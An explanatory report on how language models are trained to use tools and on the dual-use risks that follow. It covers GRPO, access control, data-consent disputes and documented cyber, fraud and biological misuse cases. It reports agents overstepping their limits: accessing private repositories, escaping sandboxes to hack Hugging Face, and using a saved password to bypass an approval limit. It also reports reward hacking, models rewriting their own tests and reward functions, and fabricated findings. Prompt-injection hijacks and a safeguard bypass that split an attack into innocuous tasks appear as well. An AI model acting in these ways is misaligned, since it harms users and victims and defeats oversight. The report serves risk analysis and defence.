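# Dual-use risks of training language models to use tools, and the role of access control and auditing in deployment

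## How language models are trained to use tools

A language model takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. By itself, it can only produce text. In tool use, some of that text triggers other software, which lets the model search the web, run a program, query a database or make a payment. Developers first got models to use tools by giving them instructions and examples. They now train models directly to use tools, and the trained models can work through many steps of a task with little supervision.

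Skill at using tools helps almost anyone who works on a computer, including people who break into other people's systems or commit fraud. A developer who improves a model's tool use therefore has to judge how much the improvement would help such people. Whoever runs the model must decide who may use it and what its tools may access, and must keep records good enough to show what happened. These judgments depend a good deal on how the training works.

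### One run, step by step

Suppose a user asks which of the two rivers that meet at Koblenz is longer. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that outside software carries out. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes the format for the company's Claude models, in which each call has an identifier, a tool name and an input. Here the tool might be "search" and the input "rivers that meet at Koblenz". The software runs the search and adds the result, a passage naming the Rhine and the Moselle, to the text the model is working from. The model then makes a second call to look up the rivers' lengths, gets roughly 1,230 kilometres for the Rhine and 545 for the Moselle, and answers that the Rhine is longer.

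A language model that makes tool calls in a loop like this, reading each result before choosing the next step, is an agent. The software around it, called the harness, offers the tools, executes the calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a method for training models to search, presents the harness's side of the loop as a short algorithm. The harness lets the model generate text until it completes either a search request or an answer. If the model completes a request, the harness extracts the query, runs the search, inserts the results between two markers and lets the model continue. If the model completes an answer, the run ends. If it produces neither, the harness inserts a sentence saying, in effect, that the last action was wrong and needs rethinking.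 The run also ends if the model reaches a fixed limit on the number of actions without giving an answer.

Parts of the harness can run in different places. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the application of the company building on the model, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure. This matters for control because whoever runs a tool can refuse a call to it.

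A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including the model's text, its tool calls and their results. Training changes the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and methods for training tool use do this using trajectories in two main ways.

### Imitating successful attempts

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu et al., 2023) is an early example of teaching tool use by imitation. A model inserted calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text, and the researchers trained it further on the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict.

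Developers now imitate whole trajectories, usually ones that a stronger "teacher" model has produced. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, drew on 1,500 queries, had the model DeepSeek-V3.1 work through them, and kept only the trajectories that solved the query and followed their guidelines. Training then minimises

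L = − Σ log π(sᵢ | q, hᵢ₋₁)

where q is the user's query, hᵢ₋₁ is everything that has happened before step i, sᵢ is the reasoning and tool call that the teacher wrote at that step, and π is the probability the model in training gives to it. In plain words, the model becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote in the same situation. The results that tools return stay out of the sum, since the model has no business learning to make them up. Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, go a little further and count tool calls double, on the ground that a malformed call is a harder failure than imprecise prose.

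Most of the work is in getting good trajectories. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes this work in unusual detail. The team ran a solver model on 168,990 tasks, and it solved 54.1% of them. They then reran the failures with a second model as an adviser, which could see hidden material about the task and offer hints but could not reveal the solution. This raised the share of tasks with at least one successful trajectory to 73.0%. Bad examples also harm the models trained on them. Some of the early training data contained calls to undeclared tools, and the first models trained on it often invented tool calls.

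Imitation can also lead a model to rely too heavily on the tools it has seen. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, plain imitation raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 43.4% to 53.8% on a benchmark resembling its training data, but lowered it from 69% to 65% on a film-database test unlike that data. Their full method reached 66.4% on the first test and 86% on the second. It adds examples of trial calls, in which the teacher tests a tool before relying on it, and a later round of reinforcement learning. The figures do not show how much each addition contributed.

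### Learning from results

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a verifier scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. *K2-Horizon* is fairly typical of the methods used in 2026. The team trained five copies of its largest model, each on a different kind of work, such as search, tool use and "knowledge work" with documents and code. Each copy acted in an environment (a sandboxed computer, a search engine, a simulated customer), and a verifier scored the results. The team then merged the copies into one model and finished with a round of imitation training to fix the remaining weaknesses.

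The simplest score is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final result was correct. Jin and colleagues give 1 if the model's final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Scoring in 2026 is somewhat more complex. For search, the K2 team had another language model judge whether the submitted answer matched the known one. For tool use, the team checked the final state of a database and added several judged criteria, so an attempt could earn partial credit. It also took points off for malformed or repeated calls.

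The objective in its usual form has two parts:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a task, y a trajectory, r(x, y) its reward, and E the average over tasks and attempts. π is the model in training and π₀ is a reference copy, usually the model as it stood before this stage began. The second part is a penalty for drifting away from that copy. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)]

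with the average taken over trajectories that π itself produces. The divergence is zero when the two models give every trajectory the same probability, and it grows as π comes to favour trajectories that π₀ would rarely have written. The number β sets the price of drifting. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, give the standard reason for paying it: without the penalty a model can degenerate into gibberish that happens to exploit a flaw in the reward.

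Developers disagree about how strong this penalty should be. *Clearing the FoG* (2026), which trains agents to search structured databases of facts, sets β at 0.03. Gao and colleagues use 0.002, and *K2-Horizon* drops the penalty. Where the penalty is used, it is only a weak guarantee that the trained model will still refuse requests the starting model would have refused as harmful, because the average runs over the training tasks. If those are all trivia questions, the penalty measures drift on trivia questions and constrains behaviour on harmful requests only indirectly.

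### Scoring a group of attempts

The objective says what to maximise but leaves open how a score should change the weights. The most common answer is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a score relative to the others, its advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

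The mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. If two of eight attempts at a task succeed, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation (dividing by eight, not seven) is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Other splits of eight attempts give the following values.

| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | A for each success | A for each failure |
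|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | no signal | no signal |

Training then raises the probability of every token the model wrote in attempts with a positive advantage A, and lowers it in attempts with a negative one, in proportion to the size of A. It leaves out tokens that came from a tool, as in imitation learning. Every step in an attempt gets the same score, so a pointless search on the way to a right answer gets as much credit as the search that found the answer.

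A rare success gets a large weight, but the model learns most from a group split evenly between successes and failures. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by the contrast between the successful and the failed attempts. If all attempts succeed or all fail, the standard deviation is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the model succeeds with probability p, a group of eight is unanimous in this way with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is about two thirds for a task it solves one time in twenty. Hard tasks therefore need many attempts. *K2-Horizon* used 128 for each task when training the tool-use copy, and discarded unanimous groups.

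Reinforcement learning can improve tool use. Lyngkhoi and colleagues used GRPO to train an agent that searches legal contracts, and its exact-match score on held-out contracts rose from 60.0% to 69.0% with slightly fewer searches per question. Such training may also extend what an agent can do, rather than only making it more reliable at tasks it could already solve on a lucky try. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares trained and untrained models as both get more attempts per task, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If training only improved reliability, the untrained models should catch up, but they did not in experiments with several small models and three training algorithms.

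The GRPO rule does not depend on whether a task is harmless. It calculates the advantage from rewards, which a checker assigns according to whether each attempt succeeded. A developer could fill the task set with software vulnerabilities and reward working attacks without changing the formula. The rule also treats a refusal like any other failed attempt. A refusal earns no reward for a correct answer, so if other attempts in the group succeed, training makes the refusal less likely. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) found in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* that even training on ordinary question-answering can make a model's refusals easier to break.

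Developers have to add safety deliberately. They can, for example, include a term for harm in the reward or teach refusals at another stage of training. Two of the 30 public datasets that the K2 team prepared for imitation are on safety, and they supply about 175,000 of the 16.6 million examples.

### Dual use

A dual-use capability can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Exploit development, which means turning a software flaw into a working attack, is a clear example because it is done both by criminals and by the security staff who test a company's defences. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model whose weights its Chinese developer scheduled for public release, scored 32% on an exploit development benchmark, which measures how well a model does this work regardless of who is using it.

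Tool training is dual-use in a broader way, because developers try to make the skill general. For search and tool-use data, *K2-Horizon* describes randomising the tools' names, parameters, descriptions and result formats, so that the model learns to work from whatever description it is given. This makes the model more useful to honest customers with unusual software, but it also enables the model to operate tools its developer would never have supplied, even if every tool used in training was harmless.

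### Two kinds of access control

If a model's skill with tools cannot be confined to good uses, preventing misuse depends in large part on the conditions under which people and agents can use that skill. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, from the US standards institute NIST, assigns responsibility for managing the risks of agents to developers, deployers and users. Much of this work is usually called "access control", but the term covers two different things.

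User access control limits who may use a model or its riskier abilities. For example, a developer might offer help with exploit development only to security firms whose identity it has checked. Tool permissions limit which tools and data a deployed agent may use and which actions it may take, regardless of who is asking. An agent that answers customers' billing questions may need to read billing records but probably doesn't need to issue refunds.

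Vetting users and limiting what the agent can access don't substitute for each other. A fraudster with a convincing account passes the vetting and may need only an ordinary search tool. Vetting also can't stop an agent from reaching something it shouldn't when every user is legitimate, as happened to the K2 team during its own training runs. The team gave its sandboxes an access token to get around a limit on requests to GitHub, the code-hosting site. The token accidentally gave the agents access to the team's private repositories as well, where they could find solutions to the tasks they were training on. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented this.

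## Telling a training method apart from data collection and from deception

Suppose an insurer trains an agent to process its customers' claims. People might object for different reasons, and a remedy for one objection does little for the others. If the insurer trained the agent on customers' medical files without asking them, the complaint is about data collection. If the agent misleads customers about what their policies cover, the complaint is about deception. If fraudsters use an equally skilled agent to file thousands of false claims, the complaint is about the ability that training produced.

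### When the harm happens

A data-collection mechanism takes information from people or systems. It can wrong people by ignoring their consent, exposing private matters or breaking the terms on which they shared the information. A deception mechanism is designed to create false beliefs, and it harms people by manipulating their decisions. A training method changes what a model can do, and it leads to harm only through a model trained with it and how people use that model.

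We can tell whether the training method, the data collection or deception is at issue by asking who would still have a complaint if the developer deleted the model as soon as training ended. People whose private messages the developer had copied would, and so would people who had unknowingly chatted with a deceptive agent during its development. But if the agent had only practised on invented tasks in a sealed-off computer, nobody would have lost anything.

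Safeguards should go where the harm arises. For data collection, they belong before the data enter the training set, while the developer can still ask permission, remove names or decide not to use the records. For deception, they belong in the design of the system and in any trial on people. For a training method, most of the useful safeguards come later: measuring what the trained model can do, deciding whether to release it, restricting who uses it and with which tools, and keeping logs. The inventor of the method often controls none of these steps and can do little beyond choosing what to publish and writing an impact statement.

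The argument that training methods are neutral is easy to abuse, because "method" can be used to mean everything a developer does. The word should mean the general procedure, such as GRPO. A developer who uses GRPO to reward working attacks has chosen the resulting ability, and can't excuse that choice by saying GRPO is neutral.

The argument also assumes that the model does nothing to the outside world during development. That was safe to assume when training meant predicting text, but an agent in reinforcement learning is already making tool calls, so a developer can say that training harms nobody only if the sandbox contains the agent. The K2 agents' accidental access to private repositories was a mild case. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports a worse one, in which OpenAI's models escaped internal test environments and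 hacked into part of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code.

### How the law treats each of them

European law makes roughly the same distinctions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when an organisation collects, stores or uses information about an identifiable person. The organisation needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, and may not reuse the data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. These rules do not depend on how capable the resulting model is. Training a harmless scheduling assistant on customers' diaries therefore raises an issue under the GDPR, while training an agent to break into banks does not if the training data contain nothing about real people.

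Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans marketing or using an AI system that employs deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, where this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban applies whether this distortion is the system's objective or only its effect. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) explain in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that the Act exempts research and development done before a system reaches the market, and that the European Commission's guidelines confirm this includes systems developed solely to study deceptive stimuli. A laboratory may therefore build a deceptive agent that it would be illegal to deploy. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, where members of the public could be deceived.

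The Act contains no comparable ban on training methods. Its duties for general-purpose models, such as documenting them, fall on the company that puts a model on the market, which is roughly consistent with the argument above.

### Rating deception research by what it enables

Starace and colleagues think the research exemption leaves a gap, because laboratories have no established framework for choosing precautions. They propose four Deception Research Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for work with pathogens. A biosafety level depends on what the pathogen can do to people, regardless of what the researcher hopes to learn from it.

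A project comes under the scheme only if it involves deception, which the paper defines by behaviour. An agent S deceives an agent T about a statement φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision or action,
2. T accepts φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not act as though φ is true.

To accept a statement here means to act as though it were certainly true, so the definition doesn't depend on whether a machine has beliefs. Under this definition, S can deceive with true statements by choosing them to mislead. An agent that invents a fact and then acts on it is making a mistake, which doesn't count as deception.

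Reviewers then score the project from 1 to 4 on five dimensions.

| Dimension | What reviewers assess | Score of 1 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar implication | How many of five ethical principles misuse could violate | None, or barely | All five |
| Severity | How bad the worst case would be | Inconvenience | Critical or cascading harm |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone could undo the harm | Yes, at once | No |
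| Scale | How many people it could affect | Individuals | A society, or several platforms |
| Vulnerability | Whether it would fall on people less able to protect themselves | No targeting | Targeted exploitation |

The five principles are beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability (roughly, that people can understand a system and hold someone responsible for it). The highest score sets the level:

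level = max(pillars, severity, reversibility, scale, vulnerability)

Each level adds to the requirements of those below it. Level 1 calls for ordinary research practice, such as ethics approval and documentation. Level 2 adds isolated code repositories, access logs and limits on the detail that researchers publish. At level 3, the team must develop ways to detect and counter the deception alongside the deception itself, and must get an external review before publishing. At level 4, the team must also notify regulators, undergo outside security audits and let only named, vetted people see the full method.

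Taking the maximum matters when the scores are uneven. In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model learned to give users such code without warning them. Starace and colleagues score the experiment 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2. The average is 2, the same as for an agent that bluffs in the party game Werewolf, but the maximum is 3. They argue that an average would hide the project's worst feature, that it trained a model to do undetected harm with no offsetting benefit.

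Good intentions don't lower a project's score. One level 4 project drafts amendments to real US bills while concealing which company would benefit. Its creators built it to study the problem, but anyone who reads the published method can use it for real lobbying, which is a good reason to disregard motives. The ratings may still be unreliable, because only the people who wrote the scheme have applied it, and reviewers could easily disagree about labels like "moderate" and "significant". Adopting the scheme would also be voluntary.

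The scheme does not cover ordinary tool training, because rewarding correct answers to search questions is not a way of making anyone accept a falsehood. The biosafety principle still applies. If a developer trains an agent to operate unfamiliar software, the agent's new capabilities are a better guide to the risk than the developer's stated purpose for it.

### Training on live use

Training and data collection are harder to tell apart when a deployed agent keeps learning from its own work. AgentTune, the software library that Lyngkhoi and colleagues describe, includes such a retraining loop. It records each run in an audit log. A detector flags runs that score badly or keep repeating themselves, and a language model assigns each failure one of five causes, such as choosing the wrong tool or making up an output. Another component writes a corrected response and adds it to a buffer of training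 examples. When enough examples accumulate, or one of several other conditions is met, the library retrains the model in the background. It then compares the old and new models on cases reconstructed from past successes, and deploys the new one if it passes.

The audit log keeps everything verbatim. In an example based on a bank's identity checks, an applicant's name, date of birth, employer and income go into the log and then into the retraining buffer. The logging component has no way to redact them, so a company that handles personal data has to add its own redaction step. Outsiders can also influence the buffer through what they send to the agent. The final comparison measures accuracy without checking where the examples came from, so a model that had learned from poisoned examples could pass. No person has to approve the new model before it starts serving customers. Lyngkhoi and colleagues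 disclose all of this and advise operators who accept untrusted traffic to treat the buffer as possibly influenced by an attacker.

The same reinforcement-learning library trained the contract-search agent from the previous section, using 3,992 questions that a language model wrote from 90 contracts in a published dataset. But only the retraining loop puts customers' personal records into the training data. The loop is best understood as a training method combined with data collection, and it needs safeguards for both.

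A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 was also about the data rather than the method. Daybreak Blue is the part of the company's trusted-access programme that helps vetted defenders find and patch security flaws. Participants have to turn on extra account protection, which switches off the setting that lets OpenAI train on their conversations. In late October, OpenAI e-mailed them that from 29 November it would train on Daybreak Blue sessions from personal accounts even with that setting off, as Cornelißen reports in *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* (2026). Business and enterprise accounts were exempt. These sessions can contain details of unpatched flaws, often from a researcher's confidential work for a client. Some users also feared that they would be training models to compete with their own businesses.

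After protests, OpenAI sent a second e-mail promising a separate opt-out, according to Cornelißen, who relied on another news site's account. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, then told Johnson that users could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data only to prevent abuse. But in its original notice, OpenAI had said more broadly that it would use the sessions "to improve our models, including to help strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse".

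OpenAI had a fair reason to want these data, since misuse of its security tools is likely to show up in sessions where people look for security flaws. But safeguards often include models trained on examples to recognise misuse, so "safety purposes" and "training" can overlap. Users needed to know which models would be trained on their sessions and whether they could refuse, and they could not have learned either from knowing the training algorithm.

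Ordinary users face a similar question with less warning. Barrett notes in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026) that most major chatbots are trained on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out.

### Copying a rival's skill

Imitation training needs good trajectories, and some developers have taken them from a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counts more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. The campaigns targeted Claude's skills in agentic reasoning, tool use and coding.

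Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher, and Anthropic describes the practice as widely used and legitimate. The imitation formula in the previous section is the same whether or not the teacher's owner has agreed. Gao and colleagues used it to train a model on outputs from DeepSeek-V3.1, whose developer had published its weights. Anthropic objects that the companies used fraudulent accounts, broke its terms of service and got around its restrictions on where it sells access.

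Other accounts make the same distinction. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about a campaign that began by July 2026, defines "adversarial distillation" as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns ...*. It calls distillation a legitimate and useful technique, then accuses six companies, including the three that Anthropic named, of violating American companies' terms of use.

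The people running the accounts are responsible for the deception in these cases, and the model they train could still turn out honest. The objection to the data collection is unusual because it rests more on contract than on privacy, since the material is mostly machine-written text. Reasonable people can disagree about how far a company should be able to stop customers from training on text they have paid for, but opening thousands of fraudulent accounts is harder to defend.

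Anthropic also warns that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. This is plausible, since trajectories chosen for successful tool use probably contain few refusals. But Anthropic gives no measurements, and it has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors. The same worry would apply to a licensed copy. Anthropic's permission would resolve the complaint about data, but someone would still have to test what the copy could do and which requests it would refuse.

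### Dishonesty that nobody designed

A training method can also produce deception that its developer never wanted. An outcome reward gives a model credit for whatever the checker accepts. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to repair a program, and an attempt gets a reward of 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. In seven attempts it fails and says so, and in the eighth it rewrites the tests and reports a successful repair. GRPO gives the dishonest attempt an advantage of +2.65 and each honest one −0.38, the same values as if the eighth had been a real repair. Training then makes tampering more likely and admitting failure less likely.

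A 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, which Starace and colleagues place at level 4, suggests that such habits can spread. The researchers trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, starting with telling users what they wanted to hear and progressing to altering a grading rubric. Some models then rewrote their own reward function and edited tests to hide the change, without being trained to do so. Because the researchers deliberately rewarded the earlier cheating, the experiment is better evidence of how dishonesty spreads than of how often it starts in ordinary training.

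Developers have had only partial success in training such behaviour away. Starace and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues in which deliberative alignment, a technique that trains models to reason about safety rules before acting, reduced covert misbehaviour but did not eliminate it. In late 2026, OpenAI was still trying to reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. Johnson reports that the company stepped up this work after its models' unauthorised hacks that summer. It also trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident so that the model would learn to stay within the systems a user had told it to test.

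The Deception Research Levels would not reliably catch such a case in advance, because reviewers look for deception in a system's design. Starace and colleagues concede this about Cicero, an agent that Meta's researchers built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. Meta's researchers trained Cicero on truthful messages and wanted it to be largely honest. But a filter blocked messages that would have revealed its hostile plans, so it could talk about cooperating while preparing to attack. Reviewers who applied the levels at the start of the project would have had no reason to flag it.

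A training method designed without deceptive intent is therefore weak evidence that the resulting model is honest. The developer has to check the model's honesty after training, for instance by comparing what the model reports with what its tool calls did.

### Three questions for a training pipeline

A developer can separate training, data collection and deception in a mixed case by asking what new abilities the model gains, whose data the pipeline collects, and whom it could mislead. The table gives the likely answers for three common pipelines.

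| Question | Simulated tools | Live logs | A rival's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose data? | The developer's own, unless it loads real records into the simulation | The users', and those of anyone their records mention | The rival's, under its terms of use |
| Whose beliefs? | Nobody's by design, though a poor checker can reward false reports | Possibly the users', if they misunderstand what they have agreed to; a poor checker is a risk here too | The rival's, if the developer hides who it is |
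| What new ability? | General skill with tools, including real ones | Better performance on the tasks users bring, harmful ones included | Some of the rival's skill, perhaps without its refusals |

For live logs, the most urgent work is getting permission and removing personal details before training. A developer who wants to use a rival's outputs should first get a licence.

A training pipeline built on simulated tools raises the fewest problems with data collection and deception, but it isn't necessarily safe, because it may add as much ability as the other two. If the practice tools are as varied as the K2 team's, an agent trained on a simulated bank may well be able to operate a real one.

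## Tracing how a stronger tool user could be misused

Suppose a company's payment agent sends £40,000 to a fraudster. This could have happened in several ways, each requiring a different safeguard. The fraudster may have logged in with a stolen account and asked for the transfer. An honest clerk may have been using the agent when it read an invoice containing hidden instructions to change the payee. It could also have happened without any tampering, if the clerk told the agent to clear a backlog and it used a manager's saved password to get past an approval limit, paying a bogus invoice that the manager would have caught.

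### Three causes of harm

Misuse, in the strict sense, means a malicious user directs the agent, as the fraudster with the stolen account did. Hijacking means an outsider takes control of the agent by prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the agent reads. Overstepping means the agent itself goes beyond what its user or developer has allowed, usually while pursuing a legitimate task.

Better checks on who logs in could stop the fraudster but not the doctored invoice. Narrower tool permissions would have kept the agent away from the manager's password. Asking the user to approve each payment helps against hijacking and overstepping because an honest clerk can refuse. It does little against misuse because a malicious user will approve the attack, as Happe, Cito and Wachter point out in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026).

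How easily outsiders can hijack an agent depends heavily on its design. In one test collected in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), attacks compromised a GPT-4 agent in about 24% of 1,054 cases. In another, planting false memories led agents to take consequential actions 70% of the time. An agent trained to use tools well is more useful to a hijacker, even if the training doesn't make it easier to hijack.

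One attack can also combine these causes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking criminal who hijacked an AI vendor's automated testing system by planting instructions in it. The system disclosed the credentials it held, including the vendor's keys for several companies' models. The attacker then misused the stolen keys to run further attacks, though the activity would have appeared under the vendor's name. A follow-on campaign hit about thirty AI companies in four days. The attacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

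### What each part of the skill contributes

Tool use combines several abilities, and they matter to different degrees in different kinds of misuse.

| Part of the skill | Cyber operation | Fraud scheme | Biological design software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | Picking a suitable program from many standard ones | Picking the service or channel that suits a victim | Finding software that fits a design goal |
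| Filling in its arguments | Adapting a standard program to one network | Fitting a message or form to one person | Supplying the right data in the right format |
| Recovering from errors | Trying another route when one fails | Changing approach when a victim hesitates or a website rejects a form | Working out why a program failed and running it again |
| Sustaining long tasks | Keeping track of many systems over days | Keeping thousands of false identities consistent for weeks | Linking several programs into one workflow |

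Small gains in reliability matter a great deal when a task is long. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes 20 steps with probability p²⁰. That is 36% when p is 0.95 and 82% when p is 0.99. Recovering from errors also helps. An agent that gets 95% of steps right and repairs half of its mistakes has an effective p of 0.975 and finishes 60% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because real steps aren't independent. Training on harmless tasks can therefore help an attacker, because an agent that learns to notice a failed database query and rewrite it may do the same when an attack fails.

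For cyber operations, the ability to run long tasks now seems to matter more than expertise in any one technique. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). High-risk users differed from the rest in how they organised the model's work, rather than in their technical skill.

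### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-known example of such orchestration is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

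The attackers built a harness around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to security tools, most of them open-source and widely available. The harness divided each attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude they worked for security firms and were doing defensive tests. Claude explored networks, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen credentials and sorted the data it found. It kept track of each operation over several days and, at its busiest, made several requests a second.

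Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from exploration to attack and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

The 80–90% figure measures effort, not importance. The operators' small share of the work included decisions the attack could not have proceeded without. The figure also presumably excludes the work of building the harness.

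Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, claiming to have credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything it claimed, which slowed them down. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Training with an outcome reward might reduce this obstacle, because a verifier that tests each credential gives no reward for an invented one.

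### Misuse in 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic had seen this way of working spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One attacker, a French-speaking hacktivist apparently working alone, used Claude against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, targeting 42 organisations and breaking into at least 14. The month-long campaign ran entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, which let the attacker's software call the model at the customers' expense. Public harnesses for attack agents made such campaigns easier, since anyone could download much of what the 2025 group had built for itself.

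Criminals who seemed to belong to the ShinyHunters extortion group used agents to work faster. After breaching one software provider, they took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.

Error recovery can be valuable to attackers. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware. If a product did, the agents modified the malware and tried again until it passed. Defenders used to slow attackers down by publishing a way to recognise each new tool, which forced the attackers to build another. This defence slows attackers much less when an agent does the rebuilding.

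Tool use has played a smaller part in the published fraud cases. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio had advertised the apps as fully human and hired people for the video calls that Claude couldn't make. It used Claude mainly for conversation, which doesn't require a model to be good at using tools. The scheme needed software to manage the personas, but the studio could write that once and reuse it.

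Skill with tools is likely to help more with the work that supports a scam. The criminal who hijacked the AI vendor's testing system also ran bots that opened accounts on financial exchanges and marketplaces, got through their identity checks and saved the accounts for later. An agent that can use unfamiliar websites could do this without a new program for each site.

In February 2026, OpenAI also described romance scams and fake legal services, which Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* says follow long-standing tactics. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that the people behind such schemes typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use different companies' models at different stages. A single developer may therefore see only part of a scheme.

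Anthropic's five biological cases are harder to classify. The users were working scientists who had evaded Anthropic's restrictions on location or identity, and the company does not claim that they intended harm. Two involved computational work on toxins or venoms, much of it with a stated medical purpose. In another case, on avian influenza, Anthropic judged that the model gave limited, mainly clerical help. Finding out what an agent could do for someone who did intend harm requires a controlled test.

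### Seven agents and two biological tools

RAND, a US research organisation, published such a test in June 2026. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models two kinds of task. The closed models were Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. The open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6.

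The researchers first tested whether agents could choose the right software. They wrote 61 questions and asked each in two formats, one with 53 programs to choose from and one with no options. Thirty-two questions asked only which program performs a given function, and six of the seven models scored above 80% on them in the multiple-choice format. The other 29 described a specific and somewhat risky design goal. All the models did worse on those, and refusals alone did not explain the drop. But the two sets contained different questions, so the second may simply have been harder.

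Lee and colleagues then tested whether agents could operate two programs, one that predicts how mutations help viral proteins escape antibodies and another that designs proteins. The agents had to navigate each program's code, supply suitable data and run it. In the prediction task, an agent had to reproduce a calculation based on published work, and its answer counted only if it was within 0.01 of the correct value. Most agents that attempted the tasks could do them, though few succeeded every time. Many failures came from a single data-handling mistake or a small calculation error.

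The researchers also varied how much biological information they gave the agents, to imitate users with different levels of expertise, but the extra information did not reliably help. This suggests that the agents were held back less by gaps in their knowledge of biology than by difficulty supplying correct inputs and noticing mistakes, which general tool training is meant to reduce. Lee and colleagues think a person could probably prevent many of the failures by asking the agent to check its work, even without knowing the software, but they did not test this.

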